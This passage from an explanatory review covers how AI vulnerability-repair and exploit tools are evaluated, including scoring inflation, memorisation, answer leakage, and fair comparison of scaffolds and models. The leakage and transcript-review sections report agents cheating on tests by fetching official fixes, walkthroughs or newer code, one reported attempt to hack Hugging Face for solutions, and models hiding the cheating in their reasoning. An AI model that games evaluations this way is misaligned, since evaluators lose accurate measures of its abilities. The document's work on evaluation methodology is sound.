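| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 56.8 | 42.3 |
| RoboDuck | 46.5 | 39.9 | 51.6 | 29.6 |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1 | 65.9 | 63.4 | 45.3 |

The top three agents stopped the original PoC in more than 97 percent of tasks but solved only a little over half. On average, checking only the PoC inflated the solve rate by a factor of 1.83 (83.1 ÷ 45.3). The ratio varies from 1.57 for RoboDuck to 2.27 for OpenHands with GPT-5, so readers can't correct other PoC-only scores by dividing them by 1.83. Checking only the PoC can also reverse a ranking. OpenHands stopped far more PoCs with GPT-5 than with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but solved slightly fewer tasks.

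The check for preserved behaviour would be just as misleading on its own, because a tool that changed nothing would probably score quite well. RoboDuck passed this check more often than it stopped the PoC, so in some tasks it passed even though the program still crashed.

Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the PoC but failed the full validation, 41 added a check near the crash that didn't cover other routes to the flaw. Some agents removed the code that crashed. Buttercup fixed an overflow in nDPI, which analyses network traffic, by deleting the block that extracts information about encrypted connections.

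Some patches fail only the output comparison, and without it the average solve rate would rise by 8.1 points. A stricter check can also reject correct fixes, so Shen and colleagues read all 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison and found that none was correct.

Some bad patches still pass the full validation. Manual review showed that 7.1 percent of the Codex patches that passed every check left part of the cause unfixed, as did 6.8 percent of those from Atlantis. Excluding Codex's incomplete patches would lower its solve rate from 59 to about 55 percent.

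### Flaws fixed away from the crash

PatchBench leaves out the flaws that are easiest to locate. Shen and colleagues kept a flaw only if the project's developers had fixed it outside the functions in the crash's stack trace. They also compared the functions active at the crash with those active when the program first reached the code that the developers later fixed, and kept the flaw only if at most half of all the functions on the two lists appeared on both. They moved each flaw to a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code so that models couldn't just reproduce a memorized fix.

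Selecting flaws like mruby's tests whether an agent can trace a crash back to its cause. Results on SEC-bench, an older set of 300 tasks, support this choice. There, 81 percent of the patches from Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function in the stack trace. For the 92 flaws that developers had fixed outside the stack trace, 64 percent of its patches still changed a function in the trace and passed the PoC check.

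But it weakens external validity. Only 31 percent of SEC-bench's flaws (92 of 300) had fixes outside the stack trace. If Codex solved 59 percent of these under full validation, as it did on PatchBench, its solve rate on all of SEC-bench could be anywhere from 18 to 87 percent, depending on its results on the other 208 flaws. The rate would probably be towards the upper end, since fixes inside the stack trace should be easier to find.

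The inflation figure may not apply to other flaws either, because PatchBench selects flaws for which a guard at the crash site is most likely to be a bad fix. Le and colleagues didn't select bugs this way, and in their evaluation Opus 4.7 passed the PoC check about 1.5 times as often as it passed the developers' new tests. Their stricter check differed from PatchBench's, so the two ratios aren't directly comparable, but PoC-only scoring seems to overstate success on less selectively chosen flaws too.

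### Experts against the automatic checks

DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven systems had to find and patch flaws in C and Java projects without human help. The final had 63 prepared flaws, most written for the competition so that models could not have seen them before.

For their study of the competition, Zhang and colleagues also ran two patching agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, on these flaws in a laboratory. MultiRetrieval is a simple agent from the winning system, Atlantis. Each patch had to compile, stop the PoC and pass the project's functional tests, and two experts then reviewed those that passed. They found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 passing patches (37.7 percent) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (45.6 percent) were semantically wrong.

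This leaves 33 correct patches for Claude Code and 31 for MultiRetrieval, so MultiRetrieval, which was slightly ahead on the automatic checks, fell slightly behind after the review. The lead author and several co-authors are on the team that built Atlantis, but the review hardly favoured their own agent.

Some of the wrong patches stopped an infinite loop by adding a fixed limit on the number of iterations. One patch to an image library gave pixels at the edges the wrong colour. A patch to a library that unpacks archives was supposed to block links that lead outside the target folder, but it also rewrote harmless links. A patch to systemd introduced a memory leak by removing a line that frees memory.

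The competition's own scores give a different measure, the share of each system's submitted patches that counted as correct. Patches had to withstand PoCs from all seven teams.

| System | Patches counted | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Atlantis | 37 | 83.8% |
| Buttercup | 24 | 79.2% |
| Artiphishell | 11 | 100% |
| BugBuster | 4 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 33.3% |
| RoboDuck | 63 | 31.7% |
| FuzzingBrain | 60 | 23.3% |

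These rates partly reflect how each team chose to submit. RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain sent bursts of invalid patches on one or two challenges. Artiphishell fuzzed its patches for five minutes before submitting them, which may have helped, but 11 patches is a small sample. A system that was right 80 percent of the time would get all 11 right about 9 percent of the time.

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) says expert review is usually reliable but takes too much work for large numbers of patches. Zhang and colleagues spent about one person-week per agent on such review. Reviewers also disagree. In a study described by Wu and colleagues, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches for ordinary bugs. Five developers judged each patch, and all five agreed on only 118 of them. None of the reviewers maintained the projects, so some may not have known what the code was meant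 to do.

### Correct patches that fail

Adding a check that patches must pass can only lower a tool's score or leave it the same. A lower score is more accurate only if the rejected patches are wrong.

Gatti Pinheiro (2026), in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, found this out after publishing the benchmark CVE-Bench. (An unrelated benchmark with the same name tests whether agents can exploit flaws in web applications.) Five models each tried to fix 20 vulnerabilities in Python projects, with three descriptions of each flaw, for 300 runs in total. Many of the official fixes came without tests, so Gatti Pinheiro had Claude Sonnet write tests from the security advisory, the old code and the fix. Each test had to fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the fixed one.

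This requirement doesn't show whether a test accepts a different but correct fix. Five of the tests rejected valid alternatives. After Gatti Pinheiro corrected those tests, each model's solve rate rose by 3 to 7 percentage points (two to four of its 60 runs), and the highest rate reached 50 percent.

The ranking stayed the same, but four comparisons between models from OpenAI and Poolside that had fallen short of statistical significance now passed the usual threshold of 0.05. However, the reported p-values appear to be one-sided, so they count only chance differences in the observed direction. Two-sided values would be twice as large, and two of the four comparisons would again miss the threshold, at about 0.055 and 0.08.

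Larger projects have had the same problem. Wu and colleagues describe SWE-ABS, which strengthened the tests for 500 ordinary bug-fixing tasks. Its developers inspected every task and found 53 where the new tests depended on details of the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests before reporting their main results.

Evaluation software can fail a correct patch because the agent also edited the project's tests. Le and colleagues saw an agent correctly fix a flaw in the web framework Fiber and then update the project's test file. The official test changed the same lines of that file, so the evaluation software could not install the test and recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to about 32 percent of cases in one full run. Le and colleagues now restore the original test files before adding the official tests.

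Output comparisons have a related weakness, because they treat the reference fix as correct. If an evaluator had used the 2016 fix for plexus-utils as the reference, a better patch that also blocked the neighbouring folder would have produced different output and failed. Even when the reference is sound, a difference may be hard to judge. In another study covered by Wu and colleagues, reviewers examined 77 patches whose behaviour differed suspiciously from the reference fixes for ordinary bugs. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct but could not decide about the other 51, so scoring all 77 as failures would hide that uncertainty.

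An evaluator can estimate how often a check rejects good patches by running it on patches already known to be good. PATCH-SIM, an older method that compares how a program runs before and after a patch, rejected none of the 29 correct patches in a sample of machine-written ones. When its developers ran it on 194 patches written by people, it rejected 16.

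## Keeping the answers away from the model

When evaluators test a tool on a published flaw, the advisory and the fix are also public, and often a working exploit is too. Leakage occurs when such an answer reaches the model, which may have memorised it in training or may look it up during the test. Leakage can therefore inflate patch and detection scores, which are usually read as if the model had worked out the answers itself.

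### Memorisation and look-up

A model can memorise an answer from advisories, bug reports, commits that fix the bug, or blog posts that analyse an exploit. The evaluator can't remove that knowledge from the model, and usually can't check for it because the companies behind the leading models don't publish their training data.

Whether an agent can look up the answers depends on the test environment. An agent with a command line may be able to search the web, read the project's history, install a newer version of the program, or open a file that the evaluator forgot to remove. The evaluator can block this access and run the test again. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) points out that look-up can happen even when the tasks are newer than the model and so can't have been memorised.

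Suppose the company from the earlier sections reports that its tool repaired 60 percent of a set of published flaws. Either kind of leakage undermines the claim that the tool would do as well on flaws nobody has described. The company might instead claim only that the tool can repair published flaws in old software that customers still run. The tool can legitimately look up the advisory and the official fix for that job, since customers could read them too. Memorisation still weakens this claim, because it won't help with flaws published after the model's training ended.

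Looking up answers can also distort a comparison between two tools if only one of them has web search. The company might then credit its patching method with an advantage that came from web search.

### Answers found during the test

Le and colleagues traced several leaks step by step. In one run, Claude Code had to repair a flaw in xz, a Go compression package, using its default settings, which include web search. Its first four actions after reading the bug description were web requests, and the fourth fetched the official fix. The resulting patch passed both the PoC check and the developers' new test. In another run, the agent could read a folder of the evaluator's files. It opened a settings file that gave the location of the official PHP patch, and its edits were identical to that patch.

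CAISI searched its past test records for similar cases. Cybench is a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from past competitions, many of which have solutions posted online. CAISI found three instances of GPT-5 solving a task by finding the answer on the web, and one of o3 doing so. In one of the GPT-5 instances, the model downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for "HTB", which marked the flag's format, and submitted the result. Agents also found a Cybench flag that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

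SWE-bench Verified is a set of past bugs in open-source libraries. In two of 498 tasks, o3 read a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix. That is too few to change o3's score much, although CAISI warns that its search for such cases may have missed some.

CAISI had allowed internet access in those runs so that agents could install packages, and o3 sometimes used the package installer to get the newer code. A test described as offline may leave the same route open. According to the instructions for one command-line tool in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), the agent has no internet access but can install common Linux and Python packages from a mirror. If the mirror includes a later release of the target, the agent could get the fix from there.

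### SEC-bench Pro with and without the internet

In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 344 known flaws in the Linux kernel and in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. For each flaw, the agents had to write an input that triggered it. They received the source code, the names of the relevant files and the type of flaw, but not the original proof of concept.

In early runs with internet access, Codex solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks with GPT-5.5 and 105 with GPT-5.4. In the final offline runs, it solved 106 with GPT-5.5 and 72 with GPT-5.4. The drops may be due to Codex no longer being able to look up answers, but Lee and colleagues warn that the runs are not a matched comparison, because they also changed the grading and the privileges under which the PoCs ran.

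Whether a PoC passes depends heavily on the privileges it runs with. The early grading ran every PoC as root, the Linux administrator account. The final grading runs a PoC as an ordinary user if an ordinary user could trigger the flaw. Lee and colleagues took PoCs for such flaws that a root-only evaluation had accepted and reran them as an ordinary user. In the rerun, 49 of GPT-5.5's 73 PoCs failed, as did 43 of GPT-5.4's 46. The stricter rule could therefore account for the whole drop, although agents working under it often managed to satisfy it.

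The run records are better evidence that agents looked up answers. The agent opened the exact commit that fixed one flaw and downloaded the patch for another, and GPT-5.4 downloaded the original proof of concept for a third. But even a full count of these cases wouldn't measure how much looking up answers raised the score, since the agent might have solved some of those tasks unaided. To measure that, evaluators would have to run the same model on the same tasks with the same privileges and grading, changing only the network access.

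### Patches that resemble the developers' own

Memorisation leaves no web request to find, so Shen and colleagues looked for it in the patches. Before building PatchBench, they measured how closely agents' patches for the 300 SEC-bench flaws resembled the developers' fixes. Their similarity score, DiffBLEU, runs from 0 to 1:

DiffBLEU = 0.3 × B + 0.3 × K + 0.2 × S + 0.2 × D

- B is BLEU, a score from machine translation. It measures how many short sequences of words and symbols in the agent's patch also occur in the developers' patch.
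- K is the same score with extra weight on programming keywords such as `if`.
- S is the share of the agent's code structure, broken into pieces of a syntax tree, that matches the developers' version.
- D is the share of data-flow links that match, where a link records which variable's value feeds into which statement.

B and K compare only the changed lines. They distinguish added lines from removed ones, ignore comments, and replace literal values, such as the text of an error message, with placeholders. S and D also compare the surrounding code that the change depends on.

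Shen and colleagues call a patch memorised if it scores above 0.75. They chose this threshold using 100 patches from another model, Kimi K2.6. Three researchers had labelled each patch as similar or not to the developers' fix. In a second set of 100, the researchers had labelled every patch above the threshold as similar, along with 1.1 percent of those below it. That percentage implies one miss among roughly 90 patches, which leaves only about ten above the threshold. With all ten correct, the true share of false positives among patches above the threshold could still be as high as 26 percent.

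Each model wrote patches in two setups. On its own, it received the code that the developers had changed and wrote a patch without running anything. Inside an agent, it had the whole repository, the sanitizer report and the PoC, and could test its patches.

| Model and agent | Model alone, above 0.75 | Agent, above 0.75 |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 10.7% | 27.7% |
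| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenHands | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Average | 11% | 25% |

About a quarter of the agents' patches closely match the developers' own. Shen and colleagues suggest that agents recall more because they see more of the code that surrounded the fix in the training data.

A model can match the developers' fix without having memorized it, because a flaw may have one natural fix. If a function copies data without checking its length, most competent programmers will add a length check just before the copy. In an example that Shen and colleagues print from the image library OpenEXR, Codex added the same boundary check in the same place as the developers, but with a different error message and an extra change to a loop. Codex may have memorized the developers' fix, or it may have written the check as any competent programmer would.

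The formula makes such matches more likely. Two patches in the same place share most of their surroundings, so S and D can be high regardless of what the programmer has read. If both equal 1, they contribute 0.4, and the changed lines need an average similarity of only 0.58 for the total to pass 0.75. DiffBLEU also discards some of the best evidence of copying, such as odd error messages and comments. Two people are unlikely to choose the same ones, though they may easily write the same length check.

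Natural fixes could also explain why agents scored higher than models alone. An agent can test its patches and discard bad ones. If that helps it find the right repair more often, its patches will also match the developers' patches more often.

Another possible explanation is that the models with tools looked up the answers. According to Le and colleagues, SEC-bench keeps each project's full history and allows outgoing connections. Shen and colleagues state that they disabled web search for PatchBench but don't say whether they did for this experiment. The models tested alone had no tools, so they couldn't have looked anything up.

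To help separate these explanations, the evaluators could run a baseline with the same agents, offline and without the project history, on flaws of the same types that developers fixed after the models' training ended. If 20 percent of the resulting patches also scored above 0.75, memorisation would account for about 5 of the 25 percentage points.

The score can also miss memorisation, because a model may have memorised where the flaw is and what causes it, yet write the repair in its own way. The 25 percent is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much memorisation helped. Shen and colleagues say they wanted to raise awareness of the problem, not to identify particular items of training data.

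Close matches can't explain most of the agents' success on SEC-bench either. Codex passed the PoC check on 292 of 300 tasks (97.3 percent), and 66 of its patches scored above 0.75 for similarity. Without those 66 tasks, it would still have passed at least 226 of 234 (96.6 percent). Weak scoring probably inflated that pass rate more than copied patches did. Le and colleagues make a related argument about their own 112 bugs, which is that a model that had recalled the developers' fixes should also have passed the developers' tests, but many patches that stopped the PoC failed them.

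### Newer flaws and hidden answers

The simplest defence against memorisation is to use only flaws disclosed after the model's training cutoff. The relevant date is when the answer first became public, which can be well before the advisory because many projects publish a fix before announcing the flaw. The vulnerable code may be ten years old and may appear many times in the training data, along with fixes for similar mistakes elsewhere in the project. A good score on such flaws shows that the tool can find unreported flaws in familiar code, but it might do worse on code that was not in the training data.

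Restricting tests to flaws newer than the model also shrinks the sample. Few flaws qualify for the latest model, and each new model makes some of them too old. Those that remain may be unusually hard to find, because earlier testing missed them.

An evaluator can instead keep the answers secret. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on whether known flaws in software components are exploitable in the programs that use them, lets agents search the web. Security experts wrote its answers by hand rather than taking them from a public source, so a search shouldn't turn them up. Allowing web searches keeps the task realistic, since an analyst would use the web too. CAISI likewise adds private tasks to its version of CVE-Bench, the benchmark of attacks on web applications.

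However, keeping the answers secret makes errors in them harder to find. OpenZeppelin could dispute four entries in EVMbench only because it could read them. Testing on closed code hides the program as well as the answers, but it also changes the kind of program being tested, which is why the lower scores on Teamscale were hard to interpret.

### Planting, moving and rewriting flaws

Planted flaws, like most of those in the AI Cyber Challenge final, are new by design, but Shen and colleagues consider it too expensive to have experts write them for a large and varied set of projects.

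Planted flaws may also be easier or harder than natural ones. An expert who writes a flaw for a contest needs it to be triggerable, repairable and clearly wrong, while natural flaws can grow out of years of changes by people who misunderstood each other's code. A planted flaw might also stand out because its style differs from the surrounding code. A tool that flags unusual code would then score well without being able to recognize vulnerabilities. That would harm construct validity, and also external validity, because the score would not carry over to natural flaws.

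Planting flaws automatically can make the problem worse. FixReverter, a system that Shen and colleagues mention, creates flaws by undoing three kinds of conditional check. A tool that looked only for those missing checks could do very well on FixReverter's flaws and miss most others.

PatchBench instead moves old flaws into newer code. It reverses the developers' fix to get a change that reintroduces the flaw. It then searches the project's history for the newest version in which this change compiles, the PoC triggers the same error, and the developers' fix still stops it.

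This alone wouldn't defeat memorisation, because the original patch still works. The builders therefore rewrite the code around the flaw without changing what it does. They rename variables, restructure loops, swap the order of blocks and operands, and insert confusing code. They may also move a condition into a new function. The original patch then no longer fits, although a model could still have memorised what caused the flaw.

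On PatchBench, only 0 to 1.4 percent of patches from the three agents scored above 0.75. The earlier matches may have come from memory, since an agent that reasoned its way to the one natural fix should also find it in rewritten code. But the low scores could also reflect PatchBench's harder flaws, which have fixes far from the crash. About 40 percent of the patches scored zero because they changed entirely different places from the reference fix. Testing the same SEC-bench flaws before and after rewriting would be a much better comparison.

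Even that comparison would need a control, because confusing code is harder to repair even for a model that remembers nothing. Suppose the company's tool repairs 60 percent of old flaws in their original code and 40 percent after rewriting. On flaws newer than the model, rewriting lowers its success rate from 45 to 35 percent. Memory can't explain that 10-point drop, so it must come from the added difficulty. If rewriting makes both sets harder by the same amount, the other 10 points of the 20-point drop on old flaws may be due to memory.

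Evaluators also need to prevent agents from looking up planted and moved flaws. An agent that can download the public version of the program can compare it with the test copy, and the differences will include the flaw.

### Cutting the connection

An agent with web search turned off may still be able to download the answers from the command line. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had to add a feature to the book catalogue OpenLibrary. It downloaded the project's public repository, searched the history for the commit that added the feature, and took the finished files from that commit.

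Evaluators therefore need to block connections at the network level, delete the project's later history, and keep the official patch and hidden tests where the agent can't read them. Le and colleagues found no network-level block in any of the 13 benchmarks and datasets they surveyed. These safeguards also have to withstand attack. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* mentions that OpenAI models tried to hack Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, to get a benchmark's solution.

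Cutting off internet access can make a test less realistic. CAISI found that agents most often used the internet to install packages, and that in security tasks they also read documentation. Under CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, coding tests therefore run fully offline, while security tests allow package installation and access to a list of approved sites. Evaluators still need to check the approved package source for newer releases of the target.

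Project history raises a similar problem. One of the bugs that Le and colleagues used was an old bug that had returned in bluemonday, a Go package that removes dangerous code from web pages. The agent looked up the developers' original fix and made almost the same change. Le and colleagues count this as leakage but note that a developer would have done exactly the same. The earlier fix would presumably have been available to any maintainer when the bug returned, so hiding it makes the task harder than the real job. Deleting only the commits made after the vulnerable version would remove the official fix for the returned bug and keep the earlier one.

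A blanket ban can also penalise harmless behaviour. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) forbids web access and two commands that show a project's history. If an agent can't be configured to obey the command ban, a successful run that used either command counts as a failure, even if the command revealed nothing about the fix. Without web access, an agent also can't open the links and images in some bug reports, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

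### Reading the transcripts

Evaluators can also read transcripts of what an agent did, but this is a lot of work. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a set of 6,390 runs, many with transcripts of more than 10,000 words. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes using several LLMs as reviewers. Each reviewer gets the transcript, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat, and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people checked each successful one.

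*ExploitGym* (2026) builds a similar check into its scoring. An agent must break into a system through a particular flaw, and a second agent reads the whole transcript to confirm that it did. The attempt fails if the agent used an easier flaw or copied a known public exploit.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own security tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that searching for solutions online was a common method. The monitor may have missed cases, so the measured rates are lower bounds. Asking the models was unreliable, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

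Transcript review is much less effective at detecting memorisation, because a model that recalls a fix may take exactly the same steps as one that quickly recognises a familiar kind of mistake.

When reviewers find that the tool looked up an answer, the evaluator has to decide how to count that task. Suppose the company's tool solves 60 of 100 tasks, ten of them by finding the answer online. Counting those ten as failures gives a score of 50 percent. Dropping them from the test gives 50 of 90, or 56 percent. But if the tool searched mainly when a task was hard, the remaining tasks are easier than the original set. The better option is to rerun the ten with that route to the answers blocked. The score will then fall between 50 and 60 percent, depending on how many of the ten the tool solves.

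## Comparing tools fairly

The company from the earlier sections wants to show that its new tool beats the old one and that the added reviewer model is the reason. Even if no answers leak to either tool, the two may differ in many other ways, any of which could explain the extra finds. The company has to keep the following equal or report how the tools differed.

| What can differ | How it can pass for a better tool |
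|---|---|
| Model and version | A newer model may find more flaws in either tool |
| Scaffold | In a comparison of models, one may have the better scaffold |
| Prompt | One prompt may describe the kind of flaw to look for |
| Tools | Only one side may be able to run the program |
| Token and time budget | One side may get more attempts |
| Starting inputs | One side may get the names of the relevant files |
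| Human help | Somebody may restart failed runs or discard bad reports |
| Tuning | Developers may spend months on their own tool and run the rival with default settings |

What has to be equal depends on the claim. A buyer choosing between two finished products can test each with its own model and prompts, as long as both get the same tasks and cost about the same to run. To show that the reviewer helps, the company needs to compare two versions of its tool that differ only in the reviewer.

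The reviewer also uses tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. If reviewing takes as many tokens as the original search, the version without a reviewer should get a second search, which might help as much as the reviewer does.

Equal token budgets don't make up for unequal starting inputs. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026), four agents worked on the same ten vulnerability tasks and used 43 percent of their tokens to locate and understand code. A tool that receives the relevant file names can skip some of that work and use those tokens to test ideas.

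### A new scaffold on a newer model

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Test*, set agents 60 tasks in 16 C and C++ programs. In each task, the agent had to write an input that sent the program down a particular branch, such as the "else" side of a condition. In one version of the test, the agent could check how close each attempt had come. These are the pass rates for two models from the Chinese company Z.AI in two scaffolds:

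| | Terminus 2 | Claude Code |
|---|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.1 | 1.7% | 23.3% |
| GLM-5.2 (newer) | 10.0% | 41.7% |

Switching from GLM-5.1 in Terminus 2 to GLM-5.2 in Claude Code adds 40 points. Changing only the scaffold adds 21.6 points with GLM-5.1 and 31.7 with GLM-5.2. Changing only the model adds 8.3 points in Terminus 2 and 18.4 in Claude Code. A team that tested only the first and last setups would therefore be wrong to credit the scaffold with the whole improvement. Starting from the original setup, the two separate changes add up to 29.9 points. The other 10.1 appear only when both the model and the scaffold change, so they can't be attributed to either one alone.

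Each configuration had one attempt per task, so chance may account for part of these differences. But the scaffold clearly mattered, and it affected which model looked better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat GLM-5.2 in Terminus 2, by 20.7 to 10.0 percent, and lost to it in Claude Code, by 35.0 to 41.7 percent. Shi and colleagues conclude that rankings must use the same scaffold for every model. That makes the comparison fair, but the ranking may apply only to that scaffold.

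Separating the effect of the model from that of the scaffold requires at least two models and two scaffolds, tested in all four combinations. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) recommend this design in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. ("Harness" here means the scaffold, not a fuzz harness.) They tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 ordinary bug-fixing tasks, with two runs of each combination. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved it by at most 5. They calculate that the variance due to scaffolds was 7.8 times that due to models.

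That ratio depends heavily on the choice of models and scaffolds. The experiment used three models with similar scores on a public leaderboard, and scaffolds that ranged from a bare minimum to one with self-checking and error recovery. The ranking of two models reversed in six of nine possible cases, but three of those six involve a difference of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts. The experiment shows that a scaffold can matter more than the choice among similar models, but 7.8 is not a general estimate of how much more.

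*When Agents Fail* (2026) also finds that the ranking of scaffolds changes with the model and the benchmark. It points out that a scaffold with a lot of task-specific support does part of the work itself. A high score may then be correct for the whole tool but overstate what the model can do.

### What fuzzing research learned first

Fuzzing researchers faced most of these problems before LLM tools existed. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) examined 32 papers on new fuzzing methods and found problems in every evaluation. It then used more than 50,000 hours of processor time to compare AFL, a popular fuzzer, with an improved version called AFLFast.

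The winner could depend on the seeds, the files that a fuzzer starts from and repeatedly alters. On nm, a program that lists the names in compiled code, AFLFast found a median of 1,239 crashing inputs and AFL found 448 when both started from an empty file. When both started from a small valid program, the medians were 24 and 23. Yet 19 of the 32 papers used non-empty seeds without giving details.

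Running time also mattered. With another set of seeds on nm, AFLFast was ahead after 6 hours, but AFL was ahead after 24. Klees and colleagues also found that AFLFast had no significant advantage on two image and video programs that AFLFast's developers had not tested.

Many papers counted "unique" crashes, treating two crashing inputs as different if they ran different parts of the code. On one program, about 57,000 "unique" crashes came from nine bugs that developers later fixed. AFLFast found significantly more of these crashes than AFL, but its lead in actual bugs was small and not quite statistically significant. Klees and colleagues therefore recommend known bugs as the main measure, along with varied seeds, runs of at least 24 hours, and repeated runs with statistical tests.

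Six years later, many researchers still didn't follow this advice. *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers published from 2018 to 2023. Thirty left out a relevant competitor, and four left out the fuzzer they had built on. Eight gave the fuzzers unequal computing resources, although in one the competitor got more. In four of the eight, the new fuzzer got extra time to prepare before the timed run began. Another eight papers used different seeds for different fuzzers, and 45 didn't make clear whether the seeds were the same.

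The reviewers also tried to reproduce results from eight papers and could not fully confirm any of them. Several problems concern code coverage, which measures how much of a program's code the inputs run.

| Fuzzer | Problem | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| MemLock | The paper didn't mention an artificial memory limit on one target | The claimed crashes appeared only with the limit |
| SoFi | Some of the code was missing | Browser developers had rejected all seven flaws claimed in current browser engines |
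| DARWIN | No baseline isolated its new method for choosing changes to inputs | Random choice did about as well |
| FuzzJIT | It probably competed against an outdated version of its rival | Coverage was 2 to 12 percent lower than the rival's, not 16 to 33 percent higher |
| EcoFuzz | The paper used an unusual measure of success | On a standard coverage measure, it did no better than older fuzzers on three programs |
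| PolyFuzz | The published seed sets differed | Its seeds covered 814 code transitions, and the rival's covered 218 |
| Firm-AFL | Instructions were incomplete and the baseline was old | The claims were only partly reproducible |
| FishFuzz | The coverage count included checking code that only FishFuzz tracked | On one program, its lead fell from 8.4 to 1.7 percent |

Schloegel and colleagues chose these eight papers because something in the evaluations had caught their attention, so the results don't show how many of the 150 would fail. Some of the findings are also open to dispute. For example, PolyFuzz's developers said they had given every fuzzer the same seeds but had not kept the seeds.

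Most of the rules for comparing fuzzers also apply to LLM tools. A competing tool should run in its latest version, which for an LLM tool includes a current model. Preparation should count towards the budget, whether it is a fuzzer analysing the program or an LLM tool indexing the repository. An LLM tool should have some runs without hints about where the flaw is, just as a fuzzer should have some runs that start from an empty file.

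The DARWIN test suggests a useful control, in which the company replaces its reviewer with a script that discards the same share of reports at random. If the reviewer is no better than the script at separating good reports from bad ones, the reviewer's judgment adds nothing.

The 24-hour rule doesn't apply as directly to agents, because an agent may stop on its own after ten minutes and its cost depends mainly on tokens. But the reason for the rule still holds, since a tool that leads on a small budget may fall behind on a larger one. Evaluators should therefore plot success against tokens or money spent.

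### Nine pitfalls in LLM security research

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) did a similar review for LLMs in *Chasing Shadows*. They looked for nine pitfalls in each of 72 papers from eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. The papers include work on the security of LLMs themselves as well as on tools that find and repair flaws.

Two of the 15 reviewers read each paper independently and then discussed their differences. The pairs could not agree on 25 of the 648 decisions, so ten reviewers settled those together. Reviewers marked a pitfall "present" if it affected the whole paper, "partly present" if it affected some of the work, and "likely present" if the evidence was only indirect.

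| Pitfall | Meaning | Present | Partly or likely present |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Data poisoning | Researchers train on web data without checking for planted content | 3 | 17 |
| Inaccurate labels | A model labels or grades data and nobody checks its work | 8 | 7 |
| Data leakage | Training data contain test items or other information unavailable in real use | 15 | 32 |
| Model collapse | Researchers train a model on text that models wrote | 10 | none reported |
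| Spurious correlations | The model relies on features unrelated to the task | 4 | 18 |
| Context truncation | The input is too long for the model and loses its end | 14 | 10 |
| Prompt sensitivity | One fixed or vague prompt serves every model | 13 | 10 |
| Surrogate fallacy | The paper extends its results to models it didn't test | 14 | 20 |
| Model ambiguity | The paper doesn't identify the exact model | 53 | 9 |

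All 72 papers had at least one pitfall. This is less surprising given that 62 of them did not precisely identify all their models, and a missing version number was enough to count as a pitfall. None of the 62 discussed the problem.

Some of the counts are more reliable than others. The reviewers' initial agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77 for prompt sensitivity and 0.69 for model ambiguity, but only 0.28 for data leakage and 0.27 for the surrogate fallacy. Most of the leakage cases are suspicions based on the test data having been public before the model's training ended.

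Evertz and colleagues then ran four case studies. In the study of model ambiguity, they repeated an earlier experiment on detecting hateful posts, in which the model was identified only as "GPT-4". Three models that could be called by that name found 82, 41 and 62 percent of the hateful posts. One of the three was GPT-4.1, and their paper elsewhere lists another as GPT-4 Turbo, so the spread shows how much results can vary among models that share a loose name rather than how much one model changes between updates. In a second experiment, attackers got one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to reveal a secret key in 4.6 percent of attempts and another version in 16.1 percent.

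In the leakage study, adding a fifth of the test set to a small model's training data raised its F1 by 0.08 to 0.11. In the context truncation study, about half of the vulnerable functions in three datasets were longer than 512 tokens. Eight of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection used a model that could process no more than that many, so the flaw may have been cut off. Current models can process far more, so this pitfall now matters mainly for older results. In the last study, researchers trained a small model on code it had generated, and over ten generations its output became steadily less like the original code.

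These case studies show that the pitfalls can change a result, but not how much they changed the results of the 72 papers.

### Weak settings that look like inability

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for example by giving it a clear prompt, suitable tools and enough time to reason. If an evaluator does this badly, the model fails tasks it could have solved, and readers may conclude that it lacks the ability.

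Many models let the user choose how much they reason before they answer. Shi and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in Claude Code at low, medium and high effort, and it passed 25.0, 28.3 and 38.3 percent of the tasks. At high effort, it passed 23 tasks, close to the 25 that the newer GLM-5.2 passed at its default setting. When both models ran at their default settings, GLM-5.1 passed only 14. Someone who didn't report effort could therefore make the newer model look much better or hardly better at all.

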